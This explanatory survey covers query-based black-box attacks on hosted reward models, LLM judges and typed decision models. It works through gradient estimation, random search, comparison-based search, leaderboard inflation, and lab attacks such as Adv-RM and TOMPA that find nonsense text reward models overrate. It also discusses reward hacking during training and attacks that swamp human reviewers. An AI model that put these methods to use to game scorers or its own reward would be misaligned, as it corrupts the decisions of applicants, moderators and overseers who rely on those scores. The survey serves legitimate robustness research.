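# Query-Based Black-Box Attacks on Hosted Reward Models and Other Scoring Services

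## Hosted scorers and what an attacker can see

In a query-based black-box attack on a scoring service, an attacker searches for text that scores far above its quality. The attacker sends a text, reads the score, changes the text and sends it again. Black-box access means that the attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and gradients, which indicate how each small change to the input would move the score. The targets are models that grade, compare or classify text for paying customers, whose software may then shortlist an applicant or remove a post without human review.

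A *hosted scorer* is a reward model, LLM judge or typed decision model that customers can reach only through a provider's interface.

### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single number for quality. Its developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If response A gets the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

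P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 0.82. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) train their reward models with a softmax cross-entropy loss over the chosen and rejected responses, which is equivalent to this penalty when there are two responses.

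The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.82, so a raw score of 2.0 means little by itself. An attacker who raises a response's score from 2.0 to 2.6 knows the change helped, but needs the score of another response to the same prompt to calculate how much more likely the response is to be preferred over that one.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted or tuned to grade or compare responses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the items being evaluated and a context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and sometimes worked examples. The judge can give an absolute assessment of one item, compare two, or rank more than two. It writes its verdict as text, and the surrounding software extracts the number or label. The owner can change what the judge rewards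 by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing a reward model's preferences takes new training because they are stored in its weights.

Typed decision models are a recent kind of scorer that generates no text. The caller sends a *state* (the content to judge), a question, and the permitted answers, and gets back a probability for each answer. An ordinary classifier also returns probabilities, but its weights fix the number and meaning of its classes, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains. A typed decision model takes them from the request instead. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) adds that the customer's code is supposed to use the probabilities themselves to rank, route or apply thresholds, not just to pick the top answer.

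According to *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), the model internally assigns a number to every option, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The answer is therefore always one of the permitted options, whatever the input and even if the weights were random. Vendors correctly advertise this as freedom from type errors, but the guarantee does not cover whether the answer is right. A successful attack on such a model leaves no malformed output for the customer's software to catch.

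### What the services return

TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial typed decision model, in September 2026. Customers can use it only through an API. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the founder's launch post, lists scoring and judging the outputs of other language models among the intended uses, so Jev competes with LLM judges. The *Introduction* to TypeSafe's documentation describes three question types: *Choice* picks from a list, *Score* places the state on a rubric, and *Noul* estimates whether a statement is true.

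One call to a scoring service can return several probabilities and an expected score. In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), Jev assessed a support ticket about failed payouts. It gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket belonged with the billing team and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level frustration scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry), it gave "Frustrated", level 2, a probability of 0.66 and reported an expected level of 2.34. The remaining 0.34 must be on "Angry", since 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34. Someone editing the ticket could see the expected level rise from 2.34 to 2.37 even while the most likely label stayed the same.

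OpenAI sells a similar service, the Decisions API, which uses its GPT-6 Luna model to answer questions with bounded answers. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced its general availability on October 22. Two weeks earlier, the developer Simon Willison had written a client for it (Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*) and found the same three question types as Jev's. His sample query, which asked whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, returned a probability of 0.0.

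Mistral, the French AI company, uses LLMs as judges. In the basic example in its *Judges* documentation, the prompt instructs a model to grade how helpful and on-topic an answer is with a single integer from 0 to 5 and no other text. The same prompt contains the answer being graded. Mistral also offers classification judges, which return a label such as "excellent", "acceptable" or "poor", for cases where a category is more useful than a number.

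Developers mostly release scalar reward models as downloadable weights. A company that hosts one behind its own endpoint can return either the raw score or a coarser version of it.

| Scorer | What the caller asks | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | How good is this response to this prompt? | One number with no fixed scale |
| LLM judge, grading (Mistral's basic example) | How helpful is this answer? | An integer from 0 to 5 |
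| LLM judge, labelling (Mistral) | Which category fits? | One label |
| LLM judge, comparing | Which of these two is better? | A win or a loss |
| Jev, Choice | Which option fits? | The option, a probability for every option, a confidence value |
| Jev, Score | Where on this rubric? | A position on the scale, a probability for every level, a confidence value |
| Jev, Noul; OpenAI's yes/no question | Is this true? | One probability |

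An attacker can learn much more from some of these replies than from others. A raw scalar or a probability can show a small improvement. An integer grade stays at 3 through many edits and then jumps, and a win-or-loss verdict doesn't show how close the loser came.

A scoring service may also leave the decision to its clients. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes such a "Score-as-a-Service" arrangement at Feedzai, a Portuguese company whose models score transactions for fraud. The provider returns a score, and each client sets its own threshold for acting on it. A score of 0.7 may block a payment at one bank but not at another, so an outsider who learned to produce that score would still not know whether a particular bank would block the payment.

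### Who gains from a false score

Contestants graded by a model and vendors ranked on an LLM-judged leaderboard have an obvious motive to raise their scores. Job applicants may have the same motive without knowing it. *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026) reports that the talent marketplace Jack & Jill has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model, so a small increase in score can decide whether a candidate near the cutoff advances. Someone whose post is under moderation instead wants a falsely low harmfulness score.

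*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on Jev and similar models, describes two goals for an attacker. The first is to cause a wrong decision, either any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "approve" for a fraudulent insurance claim. The second, which is easy to overlook, is to overload human reviewers. Many services execute a decision automatically when the model's confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person, which Hu and colleagues call a confidence gate. An attacker can leave every answer correct but push confidence below the threshold, so that reviewers have to handle many cases the software would normally have settled.

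The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the scorer. Someone who can call it as a customer chooses the text and, with an LLM judge or a typed decision model, the question too. The customer sees the full reply and can query again immediately, as often as the provider's prices and rate limits allow. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, used this access for a harmless purpose, sending Jev 10,000 calls to work out roughly how TypeSafe had built it.

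Someone who can only submit content to an application built on the scorer gets much less information. Hu and colleagues cite a banking example from TypeSafe's documentation in which the software approves a transfer when confidence is above 0.9 and defers when it is below 0.5. The person requesting the transfer would see only whether the money moved. A job applicant may wait weeks for only a yes or a no. Each attempt requires a real application or a real post, and the submitter usually does not know the developer's question, the threshold, or even which scorer the application uses.

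The same person often holds both positions. An attacker gains nothing by raising a score on their own account, since the reward comes from the application, but anyone who can guess the application's question can test text as a customer and then submit only the finished version to the application. The attacker in JevAdvBench works this way. Hu and colleagues assume black-box access to the public API, including its probabilities and confidence values, with a query budget (a cap on calls to the target) for each attack method. Another language model proposes the edits. By default, the attacker can write only part of the state, such as a support ticket or a note on a claim. A stronger attacker also controls text inside the question, including the descriptions of the options, as might happen when sellers describe the products a shopping agent chooses among.

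The rehearsal is more useful when the attacker's guess is closer to the real question. *JevAdvBench* gives its attacker the exact question, which is an advantage over attackers facing an application that keeps its wording private.

Much of the pressure on scorers involves no hostile intent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. In best-of-n selection, they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Both procedures use the same feedback as an attacker, trying many texts and favouring those that score well. Tamber and colleagues therefore treat the model in training as an adversary that exploits the reward model's weak spots. As in an attack, the result can be poor text with a high score, which developers call reward hacking.

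### What counts as success

In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the chosen response scored 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. Suppose an application publishes any response that scores above 1.0. An edit that raises the rejected response to 0.8 changes its score but not the application's decision or the ranking. An edit that raises it to 1.1 makes the application wrongly publish it, although the chosen response still ranks higher. The rejected response ranks first only if its score rises above 2.0.

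Studies report all three standards as attack success rate, the share of attacked items on which the attack meets its goal. Tamber and colleagues use two of them in a single paper. When they edit the words of a rejected response, the attack succeeds if that response overtakes the chosen one. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, any rise in the score counts, even from 2.00 to 2.01, so the standard is much easier to meet. Hu and colleagues count wrong decisions: a yes/no probability on the wrong side of one half (or exactly on it), a wrong top option, or an expected level more than half a level from the reference. If the reference level for the payout ticket is 2, then 2.34 is correct and 2.6 would be wrong.

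These numbers measure an attack's success only if the text did not actually improve. An applicant who gets a higher score by rewriting a muddled covering letter, for example, has not attacked the scorer. One way to avoid this problem is to start from material of known quality. Tamber and colleagues use pairs that raters have already ordered. For the insertion test, they draw random sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages, which should not make an answer better.

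The other way is to allow only answer-preserving edits, which leave the correct score or label unchanged. Such edits are hard to produce reliably. Hu and colleagues instructed the model proposing their edits to keep the answer unchanged, but 2,216 of the 7,802 candidates failed a later review. Supposedly irrelevant background often included relevant facts. New "wrong" options often restated the right one, and without the review that method would have appeared to succeed on 38.4% of questions instead of 8.3%.

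The review has its own weaknesses because language models carried it out. Hu and colleagues compared its verdicts with labels from another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 52 variants that had fooled Jev. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.14 for the first stage and 0.41 for the stricter stage, and the same labels had helped to tune the stricter prompt. The reference answers also depend on models. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference is Jev's own stable answer over ten runs, although three LLM agents, working blind, agreed with nearly all of these answers. I would trust large differences between methods on this benchmark more than the exact percentages.

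Finally, a scorer can give different answers to the same input. The noise floor is how often this happens, and an attack has to change answers more often than that to show an effect. The noise floor is low for Jev, which gave 4 wrong answers (0.17%) when Hu and colleagues sent it unchanged questions 2,388 times. Noise distorts an adaptive search more than a single test, because the search uses earlier answers to choose what to try next and keeps the best result it has seen. If repeated scores for one text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 1,000 scores will be about 0.32 above the average, even though the text is the same. Scoring the winning text again after the search corrects for this. Hu and colleagues send each original and each edited version three more times, and count a success only if at least two of the three answers to the edited version are wrong.

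## What theory says about search with scores alone

An attacker who sees only scores can still estimate the gradient. Suppose the input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and f(x) is its score. The attacker moves x a short distance μ in some direction u, scores the result, and divides the change in score by μ. The quotient (f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ is approximately the slope of the score in that direction. Mathematicians call such methods zeroth-order optimisation because they use only a function's values, not its derivatives.

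### Estimating a gradient

A single slope reveals nothing about directions at right angles to it, so the attacker measures many slopes and combines them. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a widely used estimator:

(1/m) × the sum over i = 1, …, m of [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random direction whose d coordinates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its weight is positive if moving in that direction raised the score and negative if it lowered the score. The attacker steps along the weighted average of the directions and repeats the procedure from the new point. Each estimate requires m + 1 queries, including one for x itself.

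How well does the estimate align with the true gradient g? The calculation is short when f is linear, because each quotient then equals the slope exactly. The estimate equals g on average, but any single estimate is much too long, since a random direction in a large space points mostly at right angles to g. Its expected squared length is |g|²(m + d + 1)/m. The cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient is therefore about

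√(m / (m + d + 1))

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 means a right angle. With m = 100 and d = 4,096, the formula gives 0.15. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) similarly prove that for q random directions at right angles to one another, the expected squared cosine is exactly q/d. For 100 directions and the same d, this implies a cosine of about 0.16.

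A cosine of 0.15 is poor but usable, because a short step along the estimate raises the score by about 15% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine, which is about 1/41 in this case. An attacker without gradients therefore needs about 41 times as many steps as a white-box attacker. At 100 queries per step, that is roughly 4,100 queries, or about d, for each white-box step. Using more directions per step does not change the total, because progress per step grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

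Accurate gradient estimates take many queries. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.9 would take about 17,500 random directions, whereas changing each of the 4,096 coordinates in turn would recover a linear function's gradient exactly. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) also favor the coordinate method for smooth functions in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. They find that the number of samples needed grows linearly with d for both methods, but with larger constants for random directions.

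Errors in the scores limit how small the attacker can make μ. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, each score may be off by up to 0.005. These errors can shift a measured slope by up to 1 at μ = 0.01, but only by up to 0.1 at μ = 0.1. However, a larger μ also lets the curvature of f distort the measured slope more. The best μ grows with the square root of the error, and where the slope of f is below a certain threshold, the attacker cannot reliably find a direction that improves the score.

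### Priors and query counts on images

Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, where the attacker alters pixels within a fixed limit until the label changes. The attacker tries to lower the function f, which is often the gap between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) studied attacks on Inception v3, a classifier whose inputs contain 268,203 numbers. Measuring its gradient one coordinate at a time would take 268,204 queries, but a crude estimate is enough for an attack. When they gave a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates the correct sign and the rest random signs, a single step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. With a limit of 10,000 queries, NES (natural evolution strategies), which averages random directions as above, failed on 22.2% of images and needed an average of 1,735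 queries on the rest.

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. In practice, gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker has some advance knowledge, called a prior. To use it, Ilyas and colleagues borrowed from bandit optimisation, the theory of making repeated choices when one sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Their attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with two queries per round, instead of starting again at each step. The average number of queries fell to 1,117 and the failure rate to 4.6%. On the images where NES also succeeded, the new attack averaged 703 queries.

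Under Cheng and colleagues' formula, if a prior has a squared cosine D with the gradient, adding q random directions raises the estimate's expected squared cosine to D + (1 − D)q/(d − 1). In the earlier example, a prior with a cosine of 0.5 and 100 random directions give a cosine of about 0.52, compared with 0.16 from the random directions alone. An uninformative prior wastes one query per step. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, get their prior from a surrogate model, whose gradients the attacker can compute without querying the target.

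### Random search

An attacker can also search without estimating slopes. Random search proposes a change, scores the result, keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise discards it. Each proposal takes one query.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example. The attack first adds vertical stripes to the image, then recolours randomly placed squares that shrink as the search proceeds. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it needed an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against VGG-16-BN, and it failed on at most 0.3% of images. The bandit attack needed 957, 727 and 394 in the same comparison. Square Attack's median against VGG-16-BN was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

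Most of this efficiency comes from the choice of proposals. These classifiers process an image through small square filters, so a square patch fully disturbs many of them. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recoloured the same number of pixels at scattered positions instead, the average number of queries against ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. The square proposals incorporate knowledge about the target, much as a bandit attack's priors do.

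Random search also works when gradients are unreliable. Some defended models have gradients that are close to zero or point the wrong way, which is called gradient masking. On one such model for handwritten digits, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left 2.4%.

### Why text favours proposing and keeping edits

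A hosted scorer accepts only text, so the smallest change an attacker can make is to a single character or token (a word or piece of a word), and even that may have a large effect on the score. A language model converts words into lists of numbers internally, and those can be changed by tiny amounts, but an attacker can't submit them to the scorer.

An attacker could still measure the effects of many single edits, but combining them is hard because edits interact. For example, a summary and a list of sources may each raise a score by 0.2 alone but raise it by only 0.1 together. The slopes of a smooth function, by contrast, add up over short distances. An attacker also can't submit a weighted average of edits, because it isn't a text. Random search avoids both problems because it scores each new text as a whole, with all earlier edits in place.

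As with squares, the proposals largely determine the cost. A response of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about ten million single-token replacements, and most of them produce nonsense. A language model asked for sensible rewordings searches a much smaller and more promising set. The attacker can also treat types of edit as a bandit's options and use the more rewarding types more often, an approach that sometimes comes with a regret bound, as in the BITE attack on LLM judges. (A regret bound limits how far the total payoff falls behind that of the best fixed choice.)

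Random search can get stuck. If two edits help only in combination, a rule that requires every edit to help will reject both. Larger edits and restarts from different texts reduce the problem but require more queries.

### Best-of-N, the simplest attack

Best-of-N selection also works as an attack and uses no feedback during the search. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain depends only on N and the standard deviation.

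| N | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean | ln N − (N − 1)/N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 |

Going from 25 texts to 1,000 costs 40 times as much and adds less than 1.3 standard deviations.

The last column limits how unusual the winning texts can be, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the winners and the generator's ordinary output. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the expression in the column is an upper bound, though researchers have often used it as if it were the exact divergence. For example, if a generator always writes the same answer, the best of 1,000 copies is that same answer, so the true divergence is zero,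 while the expression gives 5.91.

In best-of-N sampling, a text is at most N times as likely to be selected as it is to appear in a single draw. If the generator writes a certain strange phrase once in a billion attempts, the best of 1,000 attempts will contain it at most once in a million runs. Best-of-N therefore rarely finds the odd strings that an adaptive search can build edit by edit.

Adaptive search can also accumulate gains. Suppose that scores among complete rewrites have a standard deviation of σ, and that small edits change the score with a standard deviation of 0.2σ. Ten rounds of 100 edits, each starting from the previous round's highest-scoring result, would gain about 10 × 2.51 × 0.2σ = 5.0σ. A single batch of 1,000 rewrites uses the same number of queries and gains 3.24σ. The ten-round estimate assumes that later rounds remain as productive as the first, which cannot continue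 indefinitely.

A higher score from best-of-N can reflect better text as well as scorer error. Suppose that text quality and scorer error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 25 is on average about 2.8 points above the mean. On average, half of that gain is real quality. If the 25 texts are rewordings of equal quality, the whole gain is error.

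### What noise does to a search

When repeated scores of the same text vary widely, even a short search can produce a large false gain. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on a ten-point scale, the highest of 25 scores for an unchanged answer is about 1 point too high (1.97 × 0.5).

The false record can then cause the search to reject real improvements. If the next edit truly improves the answer by 0.25 points, its score must still beat a record that is one point too high, which happens only about 7% of the time. The attacker can avoid this by rescoring the current text alongside every new candidate, which doubles the number of queries.

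Even then, comparing single scores is unreliable. If two answers differ by 0.25 points, the better one scores higher only 64% of the time. Averaging n scores of each answer gives their difference a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). For a gap of 0.25 to equal two standard errors, n must be 32, so comparing the two answers takes 64 queries. The better answer then has the higher average about 98% of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the number of scores needed, and so does doubling the noise, which is why a provider might add noise as a defence.

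Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that search with noisy scores is necessarily slower than search with noisy gradients, even on smooth, bowl-shaped functions with a single lowest point. (An attacker who wants a high score minimises its negative.) After T noisy scores, the remaining error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√T, while T noisy gradients allow 1/T. To cut the error tenfold, an attacker therefore needs about 100 times as many noisy scores, or about ten times as many noisy gradients.

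### Search from comparisons alone

Random search uses a score only to check whether the new text beats the old one. A judge that compares two responses and returns a win or a loss provides exactly this information.

Even gradient estimation loses little accuracy if the attacker learns only whether each random direction raised or lowered the score, and weights that direction by +1 or −1. For a linear function with m = 100 directions and d = 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients falls from 0.15 to 0.12. When m is much smaller than d, restoring the original accuracy takes π/2 (about 1.6) times as many directions.

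*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) gives a general result for smooth convex functions, which have no false low points where a search can get stuck. The method uses comparisons to estimate the gradient's direction, then find the best point along it, and then search a plane through the starting point. It needs on the order of d√A comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where A measures the required precision. The best methods with exact scores also need on the order of d√A queries when A is between 32 and d². The function's steepness cannot be determined from comparisons, because doubling every score would leave all the answers unchanged, but the method doesn't need it.

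Search by comparisons can still work when some answers are wrong. If each comparison is correct with a known probability above one half, regardless of earlier replies, the attacker can repeat it and take a majority vote. Real comparisons usually become less reliable as the two candidates get closer. Jamieson and colleagues allow for this and find that, under Gaussian noise, comparisons achieve the same 1/√T rate as scores, although their algorithm depends less favourably on d.

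For language models, comparisons can guide a search better than scores. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, ran an image attack on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose internal scores they could read. At each step they asked the model how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the picture contained a dog. The replies were almost always 0, 5 or 95, so they hid most small improvements. When the model instead saw the old and new images together and was asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog, its answers matched the internal scores well. It wrongly picked the new image only when the two images' internal scores were close. More often it missed a real improvement, which slows a search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

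Square Attack guided only by such comparisons changed the answers of ten models on 5.3% to 50.8% of 57 test images, depending on the model. Among the three Qwen models, the success rate rose with size, from 5.3% to 21.0% to 47.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way, but their other results are less clear. The rate was 45.6% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 26.3% for the larger Claude Opus 4.

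The finding matters for LLM judges that return a coarse grade. A customer who controls the prompt can ask the same model which of two answers is better, use the replies to guide the search, and check the grade only occasionally. The check is necessary because the model's comparisons and grades may reflect different standards.

### Climbing a leaderboard without improving

Machine-learning contests have long let contestants query a hidden scorer repeatedly. The host keeps the correct labels for n test items secret, contestants submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows what fraction of each list is correct. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits k random lists of yes/no labels, keeps those that scored above one half, and takes a majority vote among them on each item.

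Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, tried a variant that also uses the worse lists, after reversing all their labels. With 1,000 test items, a random list gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. After the reversals, every list gets at least 500 right, and the average is about 513, or 51.3%. A majority vote of 1,000 such lists is right on about 79% of items. In Zheng's experiment, the score climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions.

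Blum and Hardt used 4,000 of 12,000 labels for the leaderboard. The final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000, so its apparent skill was entirely false. They proved that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of leaderboard labels, so quadrupling the submissions doubles the inflation until the score approaches its ceiling.

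To limit what contestants can learn about the hidden labels, the Ladder mechanism reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With η = 0.05, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many lists the contestant submits, which severely limits what it can reveal. For k submissions and n hidden labels, a suitable η keeps the error of the displayed best score at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if every submission depends on all the earlier replies. With 4,000 labels, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by about 13%. No mechanism can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n).

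The protection did not make the leaderboard less useful in practice. Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its margin automatically to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. Zheng later found a way to inflate scores on this version by swapping two labels at a time, but not on the original version with a suitable fixed margin.

Multiple accounts are a more basic weakness. Zheng's bound for a contestant with M accounts is of order (M log k / n)^(1/3), and someone who opens a new account for every submission effectively faces an ordinary leaderboard. Hiding the scores does not solve this if the exact ranks remain visible. A contestant can again search by comparison, recovering every label by changing one at a time and checking which of two accounts ranks higher.

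A leaderboard score is wrong because the test set is a limited sample, so a larger sample reduces the error and a fresh one exposes the attack. When a learned scorer such as a reward model overrates a text, however, the error comes from its weights. Submitting the text again produces the same inflated score, and the provider has no sample size to increase.

The Ladder could slow an attack on a reward model by hiding small improvements, but its guarantee would no longer apply. The theorem guarantees that the displayed score stays close to a contestant's true accuracy on the population from which the host drew the test items, provided the host has correct labels. A reward model has no such labels for the texts it scores, so an edit that exploits a weakness to gain more than η would still raise the displayed score. When an LLM judge grades answers to a fixed set of questions for a public leaderboard,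 a contestant can both overfit to the questions and exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### What the theorems assume

Most of the optimisation results require an input that can vary continuously and a score that changes smoothly. Many also require convexity, which rules out false peaks. Text meets none of these conditions. Even for neural networks with continuous inputs, the theorem on Square Attack shows only that a variant of the search eventually reaches a point where the slope is almost zero. Such a point may be a false peak far below the highest score. Trying every text up to a given length would find the best one, but there are about 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens.

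The lower bounds do not show that a given scorer is hard to attack. They show that a class includes some functions that are hard to optimise, which mathematicians construct to be hard. Other functions can take far fewer queries to search. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020), for instance, introduces a method for functions whose slope depends mainly on a few coordinates. An attacker also rarely needs the optimum. Square Attack flipped labels with an average of 197 queries on images of 268,203 numbers because its proposals suited the target and it could stop as soon as the label changed. Experiments are needed to find out whether similar shortcuts exist for a particular text scorer.

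One simple guarantee carries over to text. If an attacker draws 1,000 texts independently from any generator, there is a 95% chance that at least one belongs to the top 0.3% of that generator's output by score. This holds without assuming smoothness or a normal distribution. However, it does not establish how high the top 0.3% scores, and it does not cover texts that the generator almost never writes.

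None of these search guarantees concerns quality. The image attacks strictly limit how much each pixel may change, so the picture stays recognisable and its correct label stays the same. Text has no comparable measure of distance. Inserting "not" can reverse an answer's meaning and a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged, so an attacker has to check separately that each edit preserves the answer.

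## Laboratory attacks on reward models

Researchers who download a reward model can compute its gradients, but they can also choose to use only the score it returns for each text. The model then simulates a hosted scorer that responds immediately and accepts every query.

This line of work grew out of a problem in ordinary training, which arises when developers optimise text against a reward model for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy models on its preferences, and optimised text against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues summarise the effect of size by saying that larger reward models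 postpone the decline but do not prevent it.

Over-optimisation is a weak attack, however. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, repeated the set-up and trained a language model for three times as long as was useful. On new prompts, only 1.3% of its responses had both an above-average proxy score and a very low gold score (about two standard deviations below average). Many of the other responses were good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting. An attacker has to search deliberately for bad text with a high score to find it reliably.

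### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues built such an attack, Adv-RM, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target overrates. Since a high score may be deserved, Adv-RM also scores each response with a second reward model and favours responses on which the two disagree. If the target's score R₁ is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacking model receives

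R₁ − λR₂

where R₂ is the second model's score. Otherwise it receives a lower reward that depends only on R₁. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 20.5, while one that scores 2 and 1 earns −8. The attacking model therefore learns to avoid good answers and to write text that the target finds merely acceptable and the second model rates as terrible. Both parts of the rule matter. In the gold-model test, Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts, but on only 16.4% when the two models had equal weight, and never without the condition on R₁.

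Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Four annotators judged 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced which response. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response higher and the annotators preferred the other one. Their method's success rate was 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Synonym swaps and plain over-optimisation succeeded between 13% and 24% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation.

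The human judgements matter because the LLM judges disagreed. For the 70B model, the success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks fool some judges too.

Adv-RM needs only scores from its target, 256 per update (64 prompts with four responses each), but it also needs a second reward model. That second model was public in two of the three attacks, so an outsider could do the same. The method cannot find flaws that both models share. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it therefore misses common failings such as flattery, because reward models pick up the same biases from similar training data.

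### TOMPA: optimising gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does not use the second model. Its method, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), produces text that no reader would mistake for an answer, so any high score is clearly wrong.

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes from time to time, and a language model almost never writes pure nonsense. TOMPA gets around this by scrambling the model's output before the target sees it. One round works as follows:

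1. The attacking model reads a prompt and writes eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens each.
2. A fixed mapping replaces each token with another token from the target's vocabulary.
3. The target's tokenizer, the program that converts between text and token numbers, turns the result into text.
4. The target scores this text as a response to the original prompt.
5. The training algorithm makes the attacking model more likely to write the original tokens that led to high scores, and less likely to write the others.

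Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. The first, identity mapping, keeps each token's number the same but uses an attacking model and a target with different vocabularies, so token 5,000 stands for unrelated pieces of text in the two models. The second uses two models with the same vocabulary and shuffles it randomly once, before training. Neither mapping changes after that, so the attacking model can learn which of its tokens turn into nonsense that the target scores highly.

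The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the eight responses to a prompt by subtracting the group's mean score from each score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If eight responses average −18 with a standard deviation of 2, a response that scores −14 gets a value of +2, although −14 is a very low score. The attacking model can therefore improve long before it produces anything that the target rates highly. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

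The training set was 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the test set was 100 prompts from another source, with eight responses to each. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A response succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based target: mean score | Success rate | Qwen-based target: mean score | Success rate |
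| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
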